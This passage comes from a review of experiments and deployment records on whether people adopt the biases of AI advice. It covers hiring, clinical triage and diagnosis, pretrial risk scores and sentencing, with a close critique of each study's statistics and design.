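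Guilbeault and colleagues' image-search experiment gave participants an implicit association test after a delay of days. The University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem* describes the result as a lasting effect on people's attitudes, but the participants had received no advice.

To study effects over months, researchers have to rely on records. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for AI bias in predictions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The later forecasts were closer to the answers that language models give, but mainly because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the study estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the distance towards the models,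 with a confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

This is a poor test of whether AI bias spreads. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. ChatGPT had been available for about two months, and the models used for comparison came out later. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Spiro also found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. If less expert people do defer to AI, those who consult different models would therefore mostly pick up the same errors, which would not cancel out across the population.

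The clearest sign that people can learn from a machine over years comes from the board game Go. Vicente and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that human players' own decisions became more accurate and more original after the program AlphaGo appeared. Go players study a machine's moves deliberately, and they lose games if they pick up a bad habit. A recruiter who has absorbed a tool's bias gets no such correction, because the women they turn down never have the chance to show that the tool was wrong.

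## Hiring experiments with biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people follow racially skewed advice when they choose whom to interview, and most of their participants did.

### A tick or a cross for each candidate

Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White. Two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers included the fifth, whose résumé was written for a different job, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Names and affiliations, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled race. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. The researchers call these high-status and low-status jobs.

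Anyone who avoids the unqualified candidate has to choose both candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often most of the chosen candidates were White.

Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then chose with three versions of an invented AI tool, shown in random order, that gave each candidate a green tick or a red cross. The even-handed version recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The severely skewed version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The third version had a moderate skew, taken from a simulation in which three language models ranked résumés by how well they matched a job description. In that simulation, White candidates took an average of 74% of the top places for high-status jobs. Other participants saw the same skews with the groups reversed.

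The table shows how often participants chose a White majority.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 75% | 70% |
| Severely pro-White | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The two figures for low-status jobs without skewed advice, 41% and 54%, are not significantly different. The effect of the advice also did not differ significantly between the Black, Asian and Hispanic comparisons.

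For high-status jobs, the advice had the same influence in both directions. If participants either follow the tool outright or choose as they would have alone, raising White majorities from 49.3% to 90.4% requires them to follow it (90.4 − 49.3) / (100 − 49.3) = 81% of the time. Lowering White majorities to 9.3% requires (49.3 − 9.3) / 49.3 = 81% too. Allan and colleagues had found that advice challenging a stereotype had less influence, but their participants were biased to begin with, which affects the ratio they used. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no such bias in high-status jobs, and they accepted advice that challenged a stereotype as readily as advice that confirmed it.

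### What the 90% figure measures

The 90% is a share of decisions, not of people. With a White majority in 90.4% of decisions, participants picked 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the non-White ones, an impact ratio of 0.58. This 40-point gap is close to the maximum, which was 50 points because participants had to pick at least one person from each group.

The gap is also large partly because the candidates were so alike. The researchers had chosen the four closest résumés for each job, and in 12 of the 16 occupations the remaining differences in rated quality were weak. When four candidates are equally good and one has to go, a participant can drop one with a red cross without losing a better candidate. Suppose a participant scores candidates out of 100 and adds 2 points for a tick. A candidate who deserves 70 and has a tick will beat an unticked candidate who also deserves 70, but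 will still lose to one who deserves 75. So people who give a tool very little weight can still follow it almost every time if they are choosing between equally good candidates.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that participants would pass over a better candidate for a recommended one. Including the unqualified candidate didn't test this, because the tool never recommended him. A better test would make the recommended candidates worse by known amounts and find when people stop following the tool.

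Real shortlists contain both close calls and easy ones. If a fifth of a recruiter's decisions were as close as those in the experiment, and the tool affected only those, the 40-point gap would shrink to 8 points, which would still matter to the applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment also compared applicants with similar qualifications, and found that résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names.

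Participants could not detect the moderate skew, because it existed only across many decisions and each person saw a single case. Recruiters who use a tool for months have a better chance of noticing that it favours one group.

Participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and were not selected for being recruiters. They were paid a flat fee regardless of how well they chose. Asked about their experience of hiring or managing staff, 39% said they had "a small amount", the most common answer. Experience made no detectable difference to their choices, which is weak evidence that recruiters would behave similarly.

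The researchers dropped 345 of 2,300 decisions because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in how often the tool recommended each group, leaving 1,526. Dropping decisions because of what people chose can distort a comparison, but probably not by enough to explain differences of 40 points.

Every candidate was a man, because an earlier audit had found larger disparities by race than by gender. The results therefore don't show whether people would follow advice against women as readily. The skews were also larger than most found in the audits of recent models.

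### Taking a bias test first

Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Like the test in the image-search experiment, it was a timed sorting task, but it paired race, represented by faces or surnames, with status, represented by words such as "capable" and "incapable". Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

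Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. Participants who had taken it favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs.

The statistical support is weak. The effect of task order differed between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so any benefit probably doesn't come from measuring a person's bias.

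The researchers conclude that such tests can make people more resistant to biased AI. But they found no sign that the test's effect on stereotyped choices depended on which advice people saw, or whether they saw any (p = 0.62). If the test had any effect, it seems to have changed whom people favoured in general. It may also have revealed that the study was about race, which the researchers had tried to hide by including candidates from three racial groups.

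### People who thought little of the advice

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor after the task still followed them in some conditions. For high-status jobs, advice severely skewed against White candidates lowered these participants' chance of choosing a White majority by 45 percentage points. This figure probably rests on about ten people, because only 8% of participants rated the advice as poor and they were split across four combinations of job status and direction of skew.

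A slightly larger group, 15%, said the advice wasn't important to them. Severe advice that fitted the stereotype changed their choices by only 4 points on average, while severe advice that contradicted it changed them by 49, which is the opposite of selective adherence. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people could discount the familiar bias because it was easier to spot. That is plausible, but people gave their ratings after choosing, and some may have called the advice unimportant because they had already decided to ignore it.

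### Finding the surgeons and the paralegals

Ties are less of a problem when each decision has a right answer. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight real biographies and asked them to find the four that belonged to, say, surgeons. The other four belonged to physicians, whom the researchers' models often confused with surgeons. The researchers paired attorneys with paralegals and professors with teachers in the same way, and balanced men and women in every set. They removed names as far as they could but left other cues, such as pronouns.

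The workers, recruited in 2019, made 38,400 judgements. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that relies on which words appear in a text, or from a coin flip. The screen looked the same in every case and showed no reasons for the advice.

Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of women correctly selected minus the share of men, so positive numbers favour women. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the three occupations where people showed a significant gap in at least one condition.

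| | Surgeon | Paralegal | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 | 9 | 10 |
| Bag-of-words model | −16 | 23 | 4 |
| People with its advice | −16 | 15 | 7 |
| Neural network | −7 | 11 | 3 |
| People with its advice | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coin flip | −4 | 3 | −3 |
| People with its advice | −13 | 7 | 3 |

The bag-of-words results fit the weighted-advice model well. People alone found 61% of the surgeons, the bag-of-words model found 82%, and people with its advice found 74%. The advice therefore closed (74 − 61) / (82 − 61) = 62% of the difference. Applying the same 62% weight to the bag-of-words model's gender gap of −16 points, and 38% to people's own gap of −6, predicts a gap of 0.38 × −6 + 0.62 × −16 = −12 points with advice. The same calculation predicts gaps of 17 points for paralegals and 6 for teachers. The observed gaps were −16 points for surgeons, 15 for paralegals and 7 for teachers.

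For the neural network, the weights are between 24% and 30%, and the predicted gaps are −6, 10 and 8 points. The observed gaps were closer to zero, at −3, 3 and 2 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that the network reduced human bias while the simpler model increased it.

There are reasons to doubt the first part. Each gap compares about 400 women with 400 men, so its standard error is roughly 3.5 points. The researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether the gap with advice differed from the gap without it. Paralegals and teachers also had the largest unaided gaps of the six occupations, and unusually large measurements tend to shrink when repeated. Both gaps also shrank with the coin flip.

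The result for surgeons is also harder to interpret because, with random advice from the coin flip, people favoured male surgeons by 13 points, almost as much as with the bag-of-words model, although the random advice had no significant skew. Either chance played a large part in these results or people relied on a stereotype when the advice was useless.

There is stronger evidence that people followed one model more than the other. When the bag-of-words model was wrong, people followed it between 70% and 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. For the neural network, the range was 50% to 66%, about the same as for the coin flip. Peng and colleagues suggest that people more easily understand a model that relies on individual words. People may also have made the same mistakes without the bag-of-words model, because the words that led to its errors misled them too. The researchers found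 that people's unaided choices matched the two models about equally often, but they compared all choices, not just those where the models were wrong.

### Correcting the scores of Turkish applicants

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave people more freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Participants in their experiment, mostly from Germany, saw eight male applicants for a job managing AI projects and eight for a job as a software developer. Each applicant came with a score from the algorithm, from 0 to 100, which participants could change with a slider. The applicants included pairs of equally qualified men, one with a German name and one with a Turkish name. The fair algorithm gave both men nearly the same score, while the biased one scored the man with the Turkish name about 10 points lower.

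Participants with the biased algorithm raised one Turkish manager's score by 4.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 points in the fair condition. They also lowered his German counterpart's score by more than participants in the fair condition did. Averaged over the four German–Turkish pairs, these extra changes narrowed the gap by about 4 points, leaving roughly 6 of the 10 points.

Participants partly corrected the algorithm's scores, but some of its bias still transferred to their ratings. They rated Turkish applicants about 6 points lower than in the fair condition. Because no group scored applicants without an algorithm, the experiment can't show whether participants were more or less biased than they would have been alone.

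Participants then saw two finalists. The researchers had fixed the selections, but participants believed the algorithm had chosen the finalists using their edited scores. The biased algorithm never selected a Turkish applicant. Participants were dissatisfied with 156 of its 260 selections, compared with 130 of 260 from the fair algorithm. Across both groups, the most common complaint was that the finalists should have had more experience. Participants asked for people from different backgrounds in only 44 of the 286 complaints.

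The share of people who noticed the bias may be even lower than the 41% who reported it. The researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, and 12% of people given the fair algorithm also said yes.

The paper reports some selective adherence, because people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the managers' scores more. The correlation was weak (0.156) and was the only significant one of six. It was calculated across all 260 participants, half of whom were given unbiased scores. It also counted changes in any direction, so someone who marked every Turkish applicant down would have counted as relying less on the algorithm. The result is therefore little evidence on whether prejudiced people are more willing to accept biased advice.

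### Professionals with money at stake

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a European Commission Joint Research Centre study. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times.

The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks. In the task that stood in for a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the one that stood in for a loan, they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The professionals knew each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and score on an "interview", which was a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

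A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen could show this bias openly, with two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female", and the instructions warned that relying on the tool might lead to discrimination.

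Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair one didn't reduce bias by nationality. For gender, this is bias transfer without amplification, since the generic AI reversed the professionals' original preference.

Yet the professionals gave the advice little weight. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If their own views were unrelated to the grades, they deferred to the advice in about a tenth of cases. Such weak deference could reverse the preference for women only if that preference was small, or if they reacted more to the marks beside "male" and "female" than to the overall grade.

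EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the experiment, stresses that people were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. That is correct, but both rates were low. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than too trusting. Carelessness could also explain the low rates, because someone clicking at random would choose the higher-graded applicant half the time. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

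The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one, 91% against 85% in hiring, although the researchers had no separate data to check these figures. This makes it harder to say what the professionals did wrong. If men in this sample really did more sums, gender helped predict performance. Choosing men for that reason would still be discrimination, but preferring them among equally good applicants, as in the recruiter example, would be even harder to defend.

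The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that the professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite the warning about one of them. It also shows that 51% said before choosing that they preferred men, yet the unaided choices favoured women, so stated preferences are a poor substitute for a measured baseline. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

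### Why the results differ

The table compares how much influence the advice had, using the calculations above. The measures differ, so only the large contrasts mean much.

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Estimated influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Online panel | Three of five candidates, four closely matched | 81% (severe skew, high-status jobs) |
| Peng and colleagues | Online workers | Four of eight biographies, with right answers | 42–62% (bag of words), 24–42% (neural network) |
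| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Mostly students and employees | Editing scores | About 60% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and lending professionals | One of two applicants | About 10% |

Much of the difference between copying and partial correction probably comes from the form of the decision. When candidates are equally qualified, people either choose a candidate or don't, so even a weak influence can decide the outcome, while a slider lets them adjust their answer partway. If Wilson and colleagues had asked for scores out of 100, many participants who followed the ticks might have rated the recommended candidates only a few points higher.

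The experiments also differed in how much participants had to base their own judgments on. Wilson and colleagues' participants could find little in the résumés to distinguish the qualified candidates. Peng and colleagues' workers could look for clues in the biographies, and the German participants could see two men with similar careers but different scores on the same page. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had clear views about education and income, and could apply them to nearly every pair of applicants.

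Training may not explain the professionals' independence, because they also differed from the other participants in having a financial stake, an explanation for each grade and, for the generic AI, an explicit warning. The explanations alone may not have helped much, since *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that explanations failed to offset the harm from wrong advice in another personnel selection task. Giving recruiters and members of the public the same task would be a better test of whether training matters. None of these studies involved a real vacancy, whereas the Danish recruitment records do.

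*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, another experiment in Germany, found that advice can even backfire. Participants who saw the AI recommend applicants of foreign background tended to choose fewer of them than participants without AI did. The researchers suggest aversion to algorithms as an explanation. The recommendations also had less room to help because participants without AI already chose many of these applicants.

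Selective adherence explains less of the disagreement. For high-status jobs, Wilson and colleagues' participants followed severely biased advice equally often whichever group it favored. In the Commission's experiment, professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices by the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But even professionals who never looked at the AI's advice would have agreed with it more often when it shared their preferences, so this agreement doesn't show that they followed it.

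## Experiments with clinicians and with users of criminal risk scores

The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment gave AI advice little weight, but Gaudeul and colleagues had no lay people to compare them with. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared 438 clinicians with 516 members of the public on the same task. Biased advice influenced the clinicians about as much as it influenced the public.

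### Police or medical help

Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly assigned whether each summary described the man as White or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

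One group decided without AI. The others received advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers made a biased version by training it further on just 2,000 short sentences. This version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. An unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often regardless of race or religion.

The model's advice was either a recommendation or a flag. A recommendation gave participants an action to take, such as calling the police. A flag only marked the call as having a risk of violence, and no flag appeared when the model would have recommended medical help.

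The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means that participants treated the two groups alike.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American v. White | Clinicians: Muslim v. religion not mentioned | Public: African-American v. White | Public: Muslim v. religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Even-handed recommendations | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
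| Biased recommendations | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Even-handed flags | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for half of the White men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 61% of the African-American men. These results show bias transfer without amplification, because neither group of participants showed a significant bias without AI. Adam and colleagues caution that their summaries stated race and religion outright, and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed a bias that the summaries did not.

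The experiment shows that clinical training doesn't always protect people from the influence of biased advice. But deciding whether to send the police isn't a strictly medical question, although clinicians do face similar choices about restraints and hospital guards. They might respond differently to biased advice about a diagnosis they make every week.

The experiment used GPT-2, which is long obsolete, only to produce advice with a known skew. Changes in people's attitudes to AI may matter more. The participants took part in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people who now use such systems every day might give the advice more or less weight. The skew was also far larger than the one Saravi and colleagues found in the dental advice of recent models.

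### Why flags had less influence

Participants knew that violence was the reason to call the police, so a flag for violence implied the same decision as a recommendation to call them. Yet the biased model's recommendations multiplied the odds of a call by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among the public, while its flags had no detectable effect on either group.

Adam and colleagues' explanation is that flags leave people room to use their own judgement. Someone who sees a flag still has to decide whether the risk is serious enough to call the police, whereas a recommendation tells them what to do. This fits Liel and Zalmanson's theory that people follow algorithms partly because disagreeing feels inappropriate. Sending medical help goes against a recommendation to call the police, but not against a flag.

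Another possible explanation is that participants with recommendations got a message on every call, while those with flags saw nothing when the model detected no risk, and a missing flag is easy to overlook. Showing the words "no risk of violence flagged" on calls without a flag would test this.

Flags also weakened the effect of the even-handed model's advice. Its recommendations to call the police multiplied the odds of choosing to call by 2.7 among clinicians and 2.9 among the public. Its flags multiplied them by only 1.6 and 1.2, and the 1.2 could be due to chance. In the weighted-advice model, flags lower the weight people give to the tool, whatever its quality, so they protect people from a biased tool but also reduce the benefit of a sound one.

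Clinicians seem to have avoided this trade-off by following the even-handed flags and ignoring the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. But clinicians may not have distinguished between the two kinds of flag, because a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals finds that the difference falls just short of statistical significance. By the same method, flags have a clear advantage over recommendations for Muslim men but not for African-American men.

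*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a related experiment with 35 trauma clinicians. Each saw some cases without AI, some with information compiled by the AI, and some with that information plus a recommendation. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time. This design isolates the effect of adding a recommendation. It would test bias transfer if the patients' race varied and the AI's errors were skewed by race.

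### A tool that is wrong about older patients

Doctors who copy a faulty tool treat groups of patients unequally only if the tool errs more often about one group or the doctors accept its errors more readily for one group.

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, mainly provides evidence about whether clinicians follow wrong answers from AI. The Hospitalist reported that 457 hospital clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases alone, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, rated pneumonia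 as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians alone were right 73% of the time. The standard models raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients didn't have.

These figures describe accuracy, not the gap between older and younger patients. But suppose the pneumonia model worked as well as a standard one for patients under 80, and the average effects applied to it. Clinicians' accuracy would then rise by 2.9 points for younger patients and fall by 11.3 points for older ones, widening the gap by 14.2 points. This could happen even if the clinicians had no prejudice about age. To test for such prejudice, the researchers would have to show some clinicians a wrong prediction about an 85-year-old patient and others the same prediction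 about a 60-year-old.

About half the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the 11.3-point fall without explanations. In one case the highlighted features were outside the lungs, yet some clinicians, according to the University of Michigan, still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

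A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how they influenced it. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that bone density indicates age and that the model is using age as a sign of pneumonia. Telling clinicians that "this prediction relies mainly on the patient's age" would have been a fairer test of whether explanations can expose a bias.

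Heatmaps of this kind may not add much even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

The system can also withhold some of its predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this limited the harm from following wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more real cases. If a system withheld predictions more often for one group, most of the extra missed cases could be in that group.

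### An even-handed system and a wider gap

A tool can also widen a gap between groups without being skewed. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested a system that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. The main analysis covered 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors, who each diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs. They typed up to three diagnoses, then saw the system's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

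Before seeing the system's suggestions, dermatologists got the leading diagnosis right less often on dark skin than on light skin, by 5 percentage points, and primary-care doctors by 3. On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But primary-care doctors gained less on dark skin, which widened their accuracy gap between light and dark skin by 5 points.

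Patients with dark skin still benefited. If the average gain was 9 points and the gains differed by 5, accuracy on dark skin must have risen by at least 4 points. Whether the system made these doctors fairer or less fair depends on whether one compares patients with each other or with how they would have fared without it.

This isn't bias transfer, because the system had no skew. Groh and colleagues propose that the system's suggestions make doctors consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases can be ruled out on dark skin. Without the system's help, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only White patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, which fits the idea that experience matters.

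But the system's wrong suggestions seldom misled the doctors. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of their leading diagnosis fell by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Most of the wider gap therefore probably arose because primary-care doctors adopted correct suggestions less readily for dark skin. Unlike the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, who lost accuracy by trusting a bad tool, these doctors may have trusted a decent tool too little to get its full benefit.

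Expertise may have protected the dermatologists, whose gap did not widen significantly. However, the evidence that specialists and generalists differed is mixed. The difference was significant when the researchers counted every diagnosis on a doctor's list (p = 0.034), but not when they counted only the leading diagnosis (p = 0.227).

The screen layout affected accuracy about as much as the AI did. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, the leading diagnoses that doctors made with the AI's help were less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary-care doctors. Doctors with that layout more often added the AI's suggestion further down their list.

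### What fifty physicians can rule out

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found no change in the gap between groups. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. They all saw the same prepared response for the first two questions and could ask the model whatever they liked for the other two.

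| | White male patient | Black female patient | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before AI help | 47% | 63% | 16 |
| Score after AI help | 65% | 80% | 15 |

Both groups improved by about 18 points, with no statistically significant difference between their improvements (p = 0.88). Goh and colleagues conclude that AI help improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias.

That is a reasonable description of what they observed, but a sample of 50 people is too small to rule out much. If the standard deviation of individual improvements was between 0.7 and 1 question out of four, the margin of error on the difference in improvement is 10 to 14 points. In that case, the experiment can rule out that AI help doubled or closed the 16-point gap, but it can't rule out a 5-point change like the one among Groh and colleagues' primary-care doctors. Reliably detecting a change that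 small would take roughly 400 to 800 physicians.

The experiment also didn't test biased advice. The researchers queried GPT-4 repeatedly, with and without the patient's race and gender, and its suggested answers stayed the same. The result is therefore evidence about whether unbiased advice leaves an existing gap unchanged, and can't show whether doctors resist biased advice.

The gap is odd because an earlier study using the same case found bias in physicians' answers, while the physicians here did better with the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias in such decisions may not be consistent. Each patient was played by a different actor, so the difference could also come from the acting. And because race and gender changed together, a bias about one could have cancelled a bias about the other.

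The advice is also out of date. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes answered the triage question by recommending a stress test within a few days instead of a referral to the emergency department. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a more recent review that discusses the experiment, calls AI's role in reducing physicians' bias uncertain.

### Risk scores and the defendant's race

Courts in the United States use statistical risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how 554 online workers, standing in for judges, used such scores.

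The researchers built a risk score from five facts about a defendant, including age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants, which did state race, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. About half of the participants also saw the score. All participants earned more for accurate estimates.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence in the same way as the weight of advice, but compared the average estimates of people who saw the score and people who didn't. The average influence was 0.61, above the 0.37 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and White defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants.

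This experiment is close to a fair test of selective adherence. It supports half of the theory, because participants gave more weight to scores that made Black defendants look riskier but not to scores that made White defendants look safer.

The difference in influence is small in practice and somewhat fragile. Higher scores raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White ones. That gap wasn't significant when the researchers compared defendants (p = 0.076), but it was when they counted every estimate separately (p = 0.003). The difference in influence also appeared only where the score was 10 points above the unaided estimate. Dividing by so small a distance makes the ratio very sensitive to noise in the estimates.

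Green and Chen also report that participants who saw the scores gave risk estimates above them for 30% of the Black defendants and 22% of the White ones. This difference alone doesn't show that the scores caused bias, since people who ignored them could produce the same pattern. Race also had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for facts such as prior arrests. Participants seem to have raised their estimates for defendants with long criminal records, which the scores already took into account. Because Black defendants had longer records on average, this double counting could disadvantage them even if participants didn't consider race.

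The score also made people more accurate, closing about 59% of the gap in accuracy between unaided participants and the score, for both races. Participants couldn't judge how accurate or fair the score was, but they could tell roughly how strongly it had influenced them, unlike the people in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment.

*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Chen, NeurIPS) summarises later experiments on pretrial release and lending, in which risk scores again added bias to people's decisions and also made participants more averse to risk. The weighted-advice model does not include this increase in risk aversion, which is a change in how people decide, not just in what they believe.

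### Judges and the poor defendant

Judges might do better than online workers because they know the work, or they might ignore the scores because they trust their own judgment more. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) tested 340 judges with sentencing experience.

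Each judge sentenced one fictitious defendant for a drug offence. The defendant was either a casual labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and his file either included or omitted risk assessment information. Everything else was the same, and the risk information, when included, did not vary. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probabilities of a jail or prison sentence.

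| | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | 16.8 |

On average, judges chose incarceration 52.7% of the time without the risk information and 52.8% with it, but the information changed whom they incarcerated. The difference between the two defendants' incarceration rates changed by 30.5 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points given about 85 judges per version.

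Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that judges have to weigh both how much someone is to blame for a past crime and how likely they are to commit another. Poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame but more likely to reoffend, and risk information draws attention to reoffending. The explanation is plausible, and asking judges to rate blame and risk separately would test it.

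The advice here was also even-handed, so it wasn't the source of any skew in the judges' decisions. Real instruments could make matters worse, because some use education or neighbourhood disadvantage to predict risk. This can give poorer defendants higher scores before a judge interprets them.

The researchers chose a case on the border between probation and incarceration, where a small influence can decide the outcome, as it could among Wilson and colleagues' closely matched candidates. They expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges know more about the case and meet the people involved. They also warn that the result may not hold for other offences or for lower-risk defendants.

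The two experiments differ too much to show that judges are more easily biased than lay people. One varied race and the other wealth, and the judges passed sentence while the online workers only estimated risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI and judicial decisions and find a large literature so fragmented across disciplines that it is hard to tell what is known. Finding out whether judges keep using risk scores after the first few months requires court records, because experiments with a single file or a 20-minute session are too short to show it.

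## Records of deployed systems

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs to find candidates for employers. Since 2023, an AI recommender has shown them a list of 100 candidates for each job before they start searching. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695.

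The researchers compared the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men, using an impact ratio that counts everyone with a CV online as qualified. The ratio therefore falls in a month with many vacancies for electricians, who are mostly men, even if recruiters treat male and female electricians alike.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The recommender's top candidates, all jobs | 0.70 |
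| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found in later searches | 0.88 |

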